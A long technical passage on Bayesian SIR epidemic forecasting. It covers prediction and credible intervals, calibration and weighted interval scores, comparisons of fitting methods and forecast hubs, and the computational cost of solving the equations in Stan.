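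The credible interval widens because errors in the growth rate compound. If the growth rate is wrong by 0.02 per day, the expected count is wrong by a factor of $e^{0.02\times 7}=1.15$ after a week, 1.32 after two weeks and $e^{0.02\times 28}=1.75$ after 28 days. At 28 days, a growth rate 0.02 higher or lower gives about 710 or 232 expected cases instead of 406, so the upper side of the interval is much longer than the lower side.

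In an SIR model, the interval eventually narrows again. The curves level off and then fall as fewer people remain susceptible, so a forecast for long after the epidemic has a narrow interval near zero. Around the peak, the main uncertainty is about timing, because one curve may still be rising on a date when another has already fallen by half.

### What a deterministic SIR forecast leaves out

The two parts of the variance cover only some of the reasons why a forecast can be wrong.

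| Source of uncertainty | Does a deterministic SIR forecast include it? |
|---|---|
| Parameter values | Yes, through the draws |
| Observation noise | Only if the program adds random counts to the curves |
| Chance in transmission | No |
| Future changes in behaviour or policy | No, unless transmission can keep changing after the last data point |
| Choice of model | No, because every draw uses the same equations |

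Observation noise can't replace the random transmission in a stochastic model, where extra infections on Monday cause more infections later in the week. In a deterministic model, an unusually high count on Monday doesn't change the expected count for Tuesday.

*Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (Penn, Laydon and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a branching process, a model in which each infected person infects a random number of others. It shows that part of the variance at any time carries over from earlier variance, so chance events early in an epidemic keep adding to the uncertainty. In one simulated example, the second wave was smaller than the first on average but more uncertain, even though all the parameters were known exactly and the model had no superspreading beyond ordinary Poisson variation.

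They also forecast the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong from day 60. Including chance as well as uncertainty about the parameters made the forecast's uncertainty 1.3 times as large. They then simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in the United Kingdom from 31 January to 16 March 2020 and found that there could have been more than four times as many deaths as there were.

A factor of 1.3 is a modest correction, although Penn and colleagues conclude that forecasts that leave out chance drastically underestimate risk. Chance matters unusually much in the British example because the forecast starts near the beginning of the epidemic and deliberately ignores the recorded deaths. Fitting the forecast to those deaths would have ruled out many of the simulated epidemics.

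How much chance matters depends mostly on how many people are infectious when the forecast begins. In a stochastic SIR model with few immune people, the standard deviation of the number infectious at time $t$, as a share of its mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{I_0}\cdot\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\beta-\gamma}\left(1-e^{-(\beta-\gamma)t}\right)},$$

where $I_0$ is the number infectious at the start. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$ per day, this is 69% after 28 days if the forecast starts from ten infectious people, but only 7% if it starts from 1,000. Superspreading would raise both figures, and so would a reproduction number close to 1, because $\beta-\gamma$ is then small. Penn and colleagues likewise expect chance to matter less when each case infects more than one other for a sustained period, but they consider this rare in real epidemics.

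A forecast with a constant transmission rate describes what happens if behaviour and policy stay as they are now. This mattered in Phoenix, where Lin and colleagues' model assumed a single, lasting period of social distancing. In June 2020, the counts repeatedly rose above the upper limit of the forecast.

They used these misses as an alarm. If the model is right, a count has a 2.5% chance of landing above the 97.5th percentile, and two in a row have a chance below 0.1% if errors on successive days are independent. When they added a second period of distancing to the model, the estimated share of people taking part fell from about 49% to 38%, starting around 24 May. Eight of the nine alarms came after that date, the first on 2 June. The interval was not useful for forecasting the summer wave, but the misses showed fairly quickly that something had changed.

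A forecast can allow for future changes in the transmission rate if the model treats that rate as a random walk and the program continues the walk past the last data point, with new random steps in every simulation. The simulated changes will be about as large as past ones, so the forecast won't account for a lockdown in a city that has never had one. When a decision is known to be coming, a separate forecast for each option is more useful.

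**Choice of model.** Lin and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve that can only rise to a single peak and then fall. In Atlanta, this curve put the peak in late April or early May and predicted a decline from then on, although the counts showed no clear decline.

The model that best fits the early data may not give the best forecast. Karami and colleagues fitted an SEIR model and a simple exponential curve to the first 17 days of the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco. The SEIR model fitted those days slightly better, with an average error of 5.9 cases compared with 6.5. Over the next ten days, however, its average error was 92 cases, compared with 67 for the exponential curve. Averaging several plausible models accounts for some of the uncertainty about which model to use, but only among the models included.

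### Checking the interval in BayesianFitForecast

The names of intervals are unreliable. Lin and colleagues call their band a credible interval, although it contains observation noise and is a prediction interval in the sense used here. Karami and colleagues have the opposite problem in the paper on their toolbox, BayesianFitForecast. They define the "95% prediction interval" for a date as

$$\Big[\,q_{2.5\%}\big\{\mu_t(\theta^{(i)})\big\},\ \ q_{97.5\%}\big\{\mu_t(\theta^{(i)})\big\}\Big],$$

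where $\theta^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th draw and $q$ is a percentile taken over all the draws. These are percentiles of solved curves with no noise added, so the formula gives a credible interval for the expected curve. In the example above, an interval like this would contain about half the reported counts two weeks ahead.

*Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition for a least-squares method that simulates many datasets from the fitted curve, refits the model to each, and takes percentiles of the resulting forecasts. The noise in the simulated datasets affects the estimates, but the formula doesn't add noise to the future counts. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025), which used the toolbox, describes its forecast intervals as the result of solving the equations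 for each posterior sample. It also uses "prediction interval" for the posterior range of a parameter, even though parameters can't be observed.

A formula in a paper may differ from what the software does. In the toolbox's code, as documented in August 2025, the script *run analyzeResults* takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of `pred_cases` for each date. The script *run MCMC* gets `pred_cases` from a Stan program that the toolbox generates for each run. Neither script adds noise, so the type of interval depends on how the Stan program defines `pred_cases`.

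The published results suggest that the Stan program adds noise. In the San Francisco example with Poisson counts, the transmission rate was the only unknown, and its 95% interval ran from 0.70 to 0.73 per day. Because the incubation and recovery rates were fixed, the growth rate varies by only about 0.013 per day across that interval, so the solved curves would differ by about 4% after three days and 24% after 17. On a day with five expected cases, a 4% band would be 0.2 of a case wide and would nearly always miss a whole-number count. But the published band contains 15 of the 17 counts, and the band from the negative binomial version contains all 17, which is very hard to explain without noise.

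The variable's name also fits this reading, since `pred_cases` holds random negative binomial counts in the SIR code from *Attempt to generate prior predictive samples from SIR model*, a post on Stan's forum. The toolbox's intervals are therefore probably real prediction intervals, and the paper's formula is probably incomplete.

Later in *run analyzeResults*, the code also uses `pred_cases` as the expected count when it computes the deviance information criterion, a score for comparing models. The score is wrong if `pred_cases` contains noise, because random counts then replace the expected ones, but without noise the interval is too narrow for future counts.

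Karami and colleagues released version 1.1.1 in August 2026, and its code may differ. Users can check their own runs by opening `ode_model.stan`, which the toolbox generates. If the definition of `pred_cases` contains a random-number function, such as `poisson_rng` or `neg_binomial_2_rng`, the interval includes observation noise.

Adding noise is necessary for a prediction interval, but it doesn't make the interval reliable. In the same San Francisco example, the Poisson band contained only one of the next ten counts, while the negative binomial band contained all ten.

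### Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals

A distribution has many ranges that contain 95% of the probability, so forecasters also have to specify which one they report. An *equal-tailed interval* leaves 2.5% of the probability below it and 2.5% above it. In a *highest-density interval*, every value inside has a higher density than any value outside. For a distribution with one peak, this is the shortest 95% interval.

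Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals are identical for a symmetric distribution with one peak, but epidemic forecasts are usually skewed towards high values. Suppose the median forecast for the expected count in 28 days is 200 and the growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.02 per day. The equal-tailed 95% interval is then about 67 to 599, and the highest-density interval is about 42 to 510. The highest-density interval is shorter, but it leaves a probability of 4.7% above its upper limit and only 0.3% below its lower limit. Someone planning for a bad outcome would probably take "95%" to mean that the expected count had a 2.5% chance of exceeding 510, when the chance is nearly twice that.

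Highest-density intervals also depend on the scale. If the program computes one for the logarithm of the same forecast and converts the ends back to cases, the result is 67 to 599 rather than 42 to 510. Equal-tailed intervals don't change, because the 97.5th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 97.5th percentile. They are the better choice for most case forecasts, except those with two separate peaks, such as when an outbreak either dies out or becomes large. The middle of an equal-tailed interval may then contain very unlikely outcomes, which a highest-density region can exclude by splitting into two ranges.

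The default type and level of credible interval differ between software packages and can change between versions. According to the release notes for version 6.0 of PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian modelling, the default changed from a 94% highest-density interval to an 89% equal-tailed one. The change came with a new version of ArviZ, the library that summarises PyMC's draws. For a normal posterior, the new interval is 15% narrower than the old one, although the draws are the same.

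For the skewed forecast above, the old default gives an interval of about 44 to 486, and the new one gives about 82 to 489. The upper limits happen to be nearly equal, but the lower limit almost doubles. A reader comparing weekly reports from before and after such an upgrade could easily conclude that the best case had got worse. Published reports should therefore always give the level of an interval, and also its type if the distribution is skewed.

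### Bands, peaks and totals

Software usually computes a separate interval for each date and joins the ends into a band. A 95% band made this way is *pointwise*, meaning that the count on each date has a 95% chance of falling inside. Over 28 days, an average of 1.4 counts should fall outside even if the model is right. If the errors on different days were independent, the chance that all 28 counts stayed inside would be $0.95^{28}$, or 24%. The real chance is usually higher, because all the days in a simulation share the same parameters, but it is still below 95%.

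To get a band for the whole trajectory, the program can widen the daily intervals until 95% of the simulated series stay inside them every day. If the forecast covered 28 independent days, each daily interval would need a level of about 99.8%. Only three or four of 4,000 draws would lie beyond each end on a given day, so the limits would be imprecise. Simulating several series of counts from each draw reduces the sampling error from observation noise, but not from the limited number of parameter draws.

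Pointwise bands are especially misleading about the peak. Suppose that every simulated epidemic follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1,000 cases a day and has a standard deviation of ten days. Only the date of the peak is uncertain, with a mean of day 30 and a standard deviation of ten days. On any date, many of the simulated epidemics have not yet peaked or are already past their peak. The line through the daily medians therefore never rises above about 800, although every simulated epidemic reaches 1,000.

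The upper edge of the band is misleading in a different way. It joins the high points of many different simulated epidemics, and no single epidemic follows it. Each epidemic is above 970 for only about five days, but the upper edge stays above 970 from day 10 to day 50, so a reader could mistake it for a worst case of 40 days near the maximum.

The solution is to compute the quantity of interest within each simulation before taking quantiles. For the peak, the program records the highest count and its date in every simulated epidemic, which gives one distribution for the height and another for the date. In the example, every simulation peaks at 1,000, and the 95% interval for the date is day 10 to day 50. The same method gives the probability that hospital beds run out at any time in the next month, which is the share of simulations in which demand exceeds capacity on at least one day. This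 probability cannot be calculated from a daily band.

The interval for a total should also be calculated from totals within each simulation. With 200 expected cases a day and a $1/\phi$ of 0.12, the 95% interval for each day is roughly 85 to 360. Adding up the daily limits over 28 days gives 2,400 to 10,100 cases. Adding up the counts within each simulation gives about 4,900 to 6,300, because high and low days partly cancel out. This example assumes that the parameters are known exactly and the noise is independent from day to day. If high counts tend to follow high counts, they cancel out less, and 4,900 to 6,300 is too narrow.

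## How accurate and well calibrated the forecasts are

A correctly computed prediction interval can still miss most of the later counts if the whole forecast curve is in the wrong place. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing many forecasts with the counts that followed.

### Coverage and sharpness

*Coverage* is the share of later observations that fall inside the stated interval. For $M$ observations $y_i$ with intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$, it is

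$$C=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\,(l_i\le y_i\le u_i),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the count is inside and 0 if it isn't. If a health department publishes 95% intervals for 200 weekly counts and 170 of the counts fall inside, coverage is 85% and the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

Good coverage alone does not show skill. A forecaster who knew nothing about the epidemic could reach about 95% coverage by publishing an interval from zero to the whole population, which always contains the true value, in 19 weeks out of 20 and an extremely narrow interval in the other week. Forecasters therefore also look at *sharpness*, which is how narrow the intervals are. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so it means little unless coverage is also about right.

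### The interval score and the WIS

The *interval score* combines the two. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the observation $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for any miss, and lower is better. At the 95% level $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each case by which the count falls outside the interval adds 40 points. Suppose the health department reports 130 cases. An interval of 80 to 120 has a width of 40 and misses by 10, so it scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440. An interval of 50 to 200 contains the count, so its score is just its width, 150. If the count had been 115, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 40 against 150. The narrow interval scores worse once the count is about three cases above its upper limit.

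The penalty rate of $2/\alpha$ makes the score *proper*, which means forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Raising the upper limit by one case always adds 1 to the width, and reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ if the count lands above the old limit. The change therefore improves the expected score as long as the probability of a count above the limit exceeds $\alpha/2$. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the expected score for a 95% interval is lowest when 2.5% of the probability lies above the interval and 2.5% below it.

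The *weighted interval score* (WIS) averages over $K$ intervals at different levels and also includes the median forecast $m$:

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With no intervals, the score is the absolute error of the median. If both forecasts above have a median of 100 and the 95% interval is the only one used, the narrow forecast scores (15 + 11)/1.5 = 17.3 and the wide one scores (15 + 3.75)/1.5 = 12.5. Real evaluations usually use 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%.

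The WIS is measured in cases, so places and waves with many cases dominate an average. Most evaluations therefore divide it by the score of a *baseline*, a simple forecast that repeats the latest count with some uncertainty around it. If the resulting relative WIS is below 1, the forecast did better than the baseline. Some evaluators also take logarithms of the counts before scoring, so that forecasting 10 or 1,000 when the truth is 100 is equally bad. On the original scale, those errors are 90 and 900.

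### Bayesian fitting compared with least squares

Karami and colleagues used these scores in their 2025 comparison of estimation methods. They fitted the same compartmental models by MCMC in Stan and by least squares, assuming normal errors in both cases. They computed the least-squares intervals with a bootstrap, the simulate-and-refit method described earlier.

| Epidemic | Model | Fitted after | Uniform prior on the rates | Normal prior, mean (standard deviation) |
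|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, $R_0=2$ | SEIR | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 days | 0 to 25 | True value (10) |
| Simulated, $R_0=1.5$ | SEIR | 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 days | 0 to 25 | True value (10) |
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | SEIR | 10 to 30 days, every 5 | 0 to 2, recovery 0 to 1 | 1 (0.5), recovery 0.5 (0.25) |
| Influenza, Cumberland, Maryland, 1918 | SEIR | 10 to 60 days, every 5 | As San Francisco | As San Francisco |
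| Plague, Bombay, 1896–97 | SEIRD | 12 to 28 fortnights, every 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 (2.6) |
| COVID-19, Switzerland, 2020 | SEIUR | 30 to 50 days, every 5 | 0 to 4, transmission only | 2 (1), transmission only |

The SEIRD model adds deaths to the SEIR model, and the SEIUR model separates reported from unreported infectious people. The share of infections that end up in the data (for Bombay, the share of cases that die) had a uniform prior from 0 to 1 in every case. Forecasts were made 10 and 30 days ahead, or two, four and six fortnights ahead for Bombay.

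Neither method won overall. Karami and colleagues judged which one did better in most fits for each phase of each epidemic:

| Epidemic | Early | Before the peak | Around the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, $R_0=2$ | Least squares at 10 days, Bayesian at 30 | | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Simulated, $R_0=1.5$ | | Bayesian | Least squares | Bayesian |
| San Francisco | Bayesian at 10 days, least squares at 30 | Bayesian | Bayesian | |
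| Cumberland | Least squares | Bayesian | Least squares | Least squares |
| Bombay | Bayesian | Tie | Bayesian | Least squares |
| Switzerland | Least squares at 10 days, Bayesian at 30 | Bayesian | Bayesian | |

The "Bayesian" score here is the better of the scores from two priors, which favors the Bayesian method. With the uniform priors alone, the Bayesian fits had the lower WIS at the longest horizon in 20 of the 40 comparisons, and least squares did in the other 20.

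The short-term columns of the published scores contain an error. The results are identical at 10 and 30 days for Cumberland, and at four and six fortnights for Bombay. The coverage figures are multiples of one-thirtieth for Cumberland and one-sixth for Bombay, which matches the longer horizons, so the longer-horizon results evidently appear twice and the short-term results are missing.

### One model, two failures

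In the simulated epidemic with an $R_0$ of 2, after 70 days, just past the peak, the bootstrap intervals from least squares contained none of the next 10 counts and 30% of the next 30. The Bayesian intervals contained all of them. Over ten days, the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, was 166 for least squares and about 4 for the Bayesian fits. Because the data are noisy, even a forecast from the true curve would score about 2.8 on average.

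The Bayesian fit was much more accurate here, probably because of the search algorithm used for least squares rather than Bayesian inference itself. The posterior put the transmission rate between 0.38 and 0.64 per day, around the true value of 0.5, while least squares returned 16.2. With normal errors and uniform priors over the same ranges, the highest point of the posterior is the least-squares fit, so the optimiser had most likely stopped at an inferior solution, although it started from 60 different guesses. Karami and colleagues also suspect convergence problems. The bootstrap made matters worse by simulating its datasets from the wrong curve, which gave the transmission rate an interval of 16.15 to 16.17.

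On the other simulated epidemic, the Bayesian method failed. At the peak, after 100 days, its intervals covered 40% of the next 10 counts and 13% of the next 30, while the bootstrap's covered 80% and 93%.

The parameter estimates suggest that the two failures are related. The simulated disease had an incubation period of one day and an infectious period of four. In both failures the fit made the incubation period four days and shrank the infectious period to about two hours. An SEIR model makes this mistake easy. Dividing the formula for early growth in the Swiss example by the recovery rate gives

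$$R_0=\left(1+\frac{r}{\gamma}\right)\left(1+\frac{r}{\kappa}\right),$$

which doesn't change if the recovery rate $\gamma$ and the incubation rate $\kappa$ trade places. Noise-free data could in principle tell the two apart, but noisy counts do so poorly. The swap doesn't always ruin a forecast, since least squares had also swapped the two stages in the fit that covered 93%.

A more informative prior could have prevented this. An infectious period of two hours is implausible for an illness that lasts days, but a uniform prior from 0 to 25 on the recovery rate gives a 96% probability to periods shorter than a day. The simulations therefore tested Bayesian fitting without its main practical advantage, the ability to use what doctors already know.

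### Why 100% coverage of ten counts proves little

The Bayesian intervals contained all ten counts after day 70, but ten counts are too few to distinguish a well-calibrated 95% interval from one that is considerably too narrow. If an interval's true coverage is 95%, all ten counts fall inside it 60% of the time. This still happens 11% of the time if the true coverage is 80%, and about 5% of the time if it is 74%.

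Those figures assume ten independent tests, but all ten forecasts came from one fit and shared its parameters. If the curve is right on the first day, it is probably right on the tenth, so the result is closer to one independent success than to ten.

The intervals could also be too wide. In the same simulated epidemic after 60 days, the Bayesian intervals with uniform priors contained all of the next 30 counts, while the bootstrap intervals contained only 60% of them. Yet the Bayesian forecasts had a worse WIS (25.5, against 9.9 for the bootstrap), partly because the bootstrap's median forecast was much closer to the actual counts. Testing calibration properly requires forecasts from many separate dates, and preferably from many places and epidemics.

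### Real epidemics near their peaks

On the historical data, the approach of the peak mattered more than the method. San Francisco's epidemic peaked on day 32 with 2,319 cases. Coverage of the next ten counts fell as follows:

| Fitted after | Bayesian (either prior) | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100% | 100% |
| 15 days | 60% | 40% |
| 20 days | 50% | 50% |
| 25 days | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 0% | 10% |

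In Bombay, where deaths peaked in the 19th fortnight, every method missed both of the next two counts after 14, 16 and 18 fortnights. More data made the intervals narrower without putting the curve in the right place. (The formula that Karami and colleagues give for their intervals also leaves out observation noise, but errors of hundreds or thousands of cases a day are too large for that to explain.)

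For Switzerland, Karami and colleagues give a population of 47,332,614, which is more than five times the true figure of about 8.6 million and close to the population of Spain. In a model where only immunity can end the epidemic, too large a population delays the predicted peak. The estimated reporting share can offset part of the error, but it is then not a valid estimate for Switzerland. Correcting the population probably wouldn't have fixed the forecasts, because the model also assumed a constant transmission rate and so couldn't represent the lockdown. After 50 days, its 30-day forecasts were wrong by an average of about 40,000 cases a day, when the highest real count was 1,468.

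Coverage and WIS also favoured different methods in Switzerland. After 30 days of data, the first 22 without cases, the bootstrap intervals covered 90% of the next 30 counts and the Bayesian intervals covered none. Yet the Bayesian model had the better WIS, 567 against 3,952. The bootstrap intervals were extremely wide, and the bootstrap's median forecast was wrong by an average of 5,919 cases a day. The Bayesian model had estimated a reporting share of practically zero and predicted almost no cases, which would have been a terrible forecast to act on. The ordinary WIS penalises a forecast of zero lightly because its error can never exceed the count itself.

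### Physics-informed neural networks

A *physics-informed neural network* is trained to approximate the solution of a set of differential equations, with a penalty for any departure from them. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) compared one with a conventional stochastic model that used the same SEIRD equations and 16 age groups.

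In this comparison, the neural network method was the one that used MCMC. Rama and colleagues trained the network once, over a range of values for $R_0$ and for the delay in reporting deaths. Each week, they used MCMC to estimate these unknowns from the data so far, with the network replacing the usual equation solver. They ran MCMC for 10,000 iterations and kept 1,000 draws. Apart from the replaced solver, this is the method described in the earlier sections.

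The conventional model used *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), which needs no likelihood. It simulated epidemics with many parameter sets and kept the 1,000 sets whose results came closest to the data. Both frameworks gave recent weeks more weight and forecast one to four weeks ahead. Rama and colleagues tested them on two simulated epidemics and on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London from February to July 2020.

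| Data | Framework | WIS relative to baseline | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, $R_0=1.5$ | Network with MCMC | 0.22 | 34% | 55% |
| | Stochastic model with ABC | 0.19 | 81% | 100% |
| Simulated, $R_0=2$ | Network with MCMC | 0.13 | 21% | 32% |
| | Stochastic model with ABC | 0.09 | 96% | 100% |
| London | Network with MCMC | 2.63 | 8% | 39% |
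| | Stochastic model with ABC | 3.88 | 18% | 44% |

Both frameworks easily beat the baseline on the simulated data, but the network's intervals were far too narrow. They reflected only uncertainty about the parameters, so they were credible intervals for the expected curve rather than prediction intervals. The likelihood was also wrong, because Rama and colleagues generated the counts from a negative binomial distribution with a $1/\phi$ of 0.01 but fitted them with a Poisson likelihood. At 100,000 expected infections a week, the true standard deviation is about 10,000, but a Poisson distribution's is only 316.

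In fits to the whole epidemic with an $R_0$ of 2, the network's estimate was off by 1.1% and the stochastic model's by 2.0%. But the true value lay just outside the network's 90% interval and inside the stochastic model's, which was about seven times as wide.

In London, both frameworks did much worse than a baseline that repeats last week's count. During the growth phase and around the peak, they overestimated deaths by a factor of about two at one week ahead and four to seven at three or four weeks. Neither included the lockdown, and both restricted $R_0$ to values between 1.3 and 3. Under those limits, an epidemic can shrink only after roughly $1-1/1.3$, or 23%, of the population is immune. The baseline has no such limits, and its 90% intervals covered 79% of the counts.

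The network had the lower error in London, but it's hard to attribute this to either the network or MCMC, because the frameworks differed in their solver, fitting method and treatment of chance, and the London data cover a single wave. Discarding old data is a crude way to let transmission change over time. Using only the last five weeks, equally weighted, raised the coverage of the network's 90% intervals from 39% to 62% but barely changed the stochastic model's coverage.

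### What the forecast hubs found

*Forecast hubs* provide much broader evidence. Each week, independent teams submit forecasts in a common format before anyone knows the outcome, and the hub scores them all in the same way. It also combines them into an *ensemble*, usually by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If three models' upper limits are 150, 180 and 900 admissions, the ensemble's limit is 180, however extreme the highest forecast is.

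The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which has run since April 2020, produced an ensemble that gave the most consistently accurate predictions of deaths, according to UMass Amherst, where the hub is based. The hub has also tried a version that gives more weight to models with good recent scores. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* describes both versions and notes that the ensemble may not be the most accurate on a given date but performs more stably than other models.

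For influenza, the longest record comes from FluSight, a forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons, up to 2024–25, in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. In the six seasons before the pandemic, when teams forecast doctor visits for influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than machine learning models and mechanistic models, which include SIR models. In the four later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference between the types. CDC's ensemble forecast was among the best every year.

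Statistical models can also forecast poorly. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), a plain spline forecast of influenza admissions did worse than both a naive forecast and the ensemble. Its average WIS was 30, compared with 22.3 for the naive forecast and 19.6 for the ensemble.

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored the 28 models with enough forecasts. Only one beat the ensemble, and nine did worse than the baseline. Nine models, including the ensemble, had coverage above 90% for their 95% intervals over the whole season.

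The forecasts missed mainly at the turning points. Admissions began to rise in early November and peaked in the week ending 30 December. The ensemble's 50% interval missed the November rise and the January decline, and coverage across the models was lowest on 30 December. A seasonal average can hide these misses. For example, if coverage is 97% in 26 quiet weeks and 60% in the four weeks around the peak, the average is still 92%.

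European results are similar. RespiCast, a hub for 26 countries, collects forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, but its intervals tended to be somewhat too narrow.

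Whole-season outlooks are a different task, and errors for individual diseases can cancel out in the combined total. In August 2025, CDC published an outlook for the coming winter's respiratory diseases. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected.

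### Forecasting models written by AI

Google's AI system, Empirical Research Assistance, has produced 14 models that outperformed the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, according to Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* explains that the system uses a large language model to write and revise programs, and a tree search to choose which versions to develop further, to maximise a quality score. For COVID-19 admissions in the United States, it scored programs by their average WIS.

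A search that tries many programs and keeps the best scorers tends to keep some that were lucky on the scoring data. Forecasting a season that hasn't happened yet removes the benefit of that luck. In the 2025–26 season, another autonomous system built on a language model and tree search forecast influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus in real time. The ensemble of its models consistently matched or outperformed CDC's hub ensembles, which human teams had built.

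This is a higher standard than in most of the comparisons above, where the rival was a baseline or a single model. The result weakens the case for relying on a single hand-built SIR model when the only aim is a good forecast of admissions over the next few weeks. It doesn't settle whether forecasters should use transmission equations, because the system's models used a variety of methods.

### Estimation method or model structure

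Hub rankings can't show how much of a model's accuracy comes from its equations and how much from the way its team fitted them. The teams also differ in their data, priors and skill. Hines and colleagues found that teams tended to forecast better the more years they had taken part, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* likewise says that measuring the effect of structure requires a comparable sample of models.

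The labels are also rough, because CDC sorted the 2023–24 models by keywords in their descriptions. It classed a model as mechanistic if the description included "SIR" or "compartment", and as artificial intelligence or machine learning if it included "Bayesian". A Bayesian SIR model fitted by MCMC would have counted as both.

Models of the same type can differ widely in accuracy and calibration. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces results from Influcast, the Italian influenza hub, in which one mechanistic model had the best relative WIS of any model, 0.54, and another had 1.64. Two statistical models fell between them, at 0.85 and 1.09. The best mechanistic model's 90% intervals covered 89% of the counts, but those of a third mechanistic model covered only 37%, even though its relative WIS was fairly good, at 0.73.

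In controlled comparisons, Rama and colleagues' two frameworks had WIS values within a factor of 1.5 of each other on every dataset. For both frameworks, WIS relative to the baseline was more than 11 times higher on a real epidemic that didn't follow their equations than on simulated epidemics that did. That factor is only a rough guide because how hard the baseline is to beat varies between datasets, but the wrong model structure clearly did far more harm than the choice of fitting method.

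Priors can matter about as much as model structure when the data don't determine an important quantity. 25 days into the San Francisco epidemic, Karami and colleagues' uniform priors gave an estimated reporting share of 74%, and the model predicted a huge epidemic still to come. Their normal priors on the rates gave an estimate of 1%, which implies that many people were already immune and the peak was near. With the same equations, data and sampler, the weighted interval score over the next 30 days (lower is better) was 5,988 with the uniform priors and 635 with the normal ones. Least squares, with no prior beyond its search limits, scored 694. The intervals of even the better Bayesian forecast contained none of the 30 counts.

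## Computing time and how it can be reduced

A health department that refits its model every week, or tests it on past epidemics first, needs each fit to finish in a reasonable time. Most of that time goes into solving the differential equations. With HMC, the run time is roughly the product of four numbers:

$$\text{chains}\times\text{iterations per chain}\times\text{leapfrog steps per iteration}\times\text{time per solution}.$$

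Every leapfrog step needs a gradient, so each solution has to include derivatives as well as the epidemic curve.

For the school, four chains of 2,000 iterations with seven leapfrog steps per iteration would require solving the model's equations 56,000 times. If the parameters were so strongly correlated that every iteration ran to Stan's default limit of about 1,000 steps, the same fit would require about 8 million solutions. Stronger priors and extra data, which the Swiss model needed for other reasons, therefore often save time. Raising the tree-depth limit can lengthen the computation. The last version of the Swiss model raised it from 10 to 13, which let each iteration take up to eight times as many steps.

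A Stan program runs faster if it computes the forecast in the generated quantities block. Grinsztajn and colleagues explain that Stan runs this block only once per iteration, but runs and differentiates the transformed parameters and model blocks at every leapfrog step. If a program fits 14 days of data but solves the equations for 42 days in the transformed parameters block to get a four-week forecast, every leapfrog step includes 28 days that the likelihood never uses.

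### Solving for the derivatives

The gradient depends on how the epidemic curve would change if $\beta$ or $\gamma$ were slightly different. There is no formula for the curve, so Stan can't differentiate one. Instead, it solves extra differential equations for the derivatives themselves. Let $s=\partial S/\partial\beta$ and $i=\partial I/\partial\beta$. Differentiating the school's first equation with respect to $\beta$ gives

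$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\frac{SI}{763}-\frac{\beta}{763}\,(sI+Si).$$

The first term is the direct effect of a higher transmission rate. The second is the effect of the changes that the higher rate has already made to $S$ and $I$.

The solver needs one such equation for every combination of a compartment and an input that varies during sampling. With $N$ compartments (here $N$ is not the population) and $K$ varying inputs, it solves $N+NK$ equations in total. For a basic SIR model with two varying inputs, that is 3 + 3 × 2 = 9. The overdispersion parameter adds none, because it doesn't appear in the SIR equations.

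When the initial number of infectious people is unknown, passing all the starting values to the solver as parameters can make $K$ much larger than it needs to be. Stan then computes derivatives for every one of them, including the recovered group's starting value, which is always zero. Grinsztajn and colleagues avoid this by solving for the change since the start, $z=y-y_0$, where $y$ holds the compartments and $y_0$ their starting values. Since $z$ always starts at zero, its starting value needs no derivatives. The unknown initial number becomes one ordinary input, and adding $y_0$ back at the end gives the compartments.

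In the SEIR model of COVID-19, 58 starting values all depended on a single parameter. Rewriting the model in terms of that parameter cut $K$ from 62 to 5 and the number of derivative equations from 3,596 to 290. The totals in the table also include the 58 original equations.

| Model | $N$ | $K$ | Equations, forward method ($N+NK$) | Equations, adjoint method ($2N+K$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, known starting values | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
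| SIR, all starting values passed as parameters | 3 | 5 | 18 | 11 |
| SIR, rewritten | 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| COVID-19 model, all starting values passed as parameters | 58 | 62 | 3,654 | 178 |
| COVID-19 model, rewritten | 58 | 5 | 348 | 121 |

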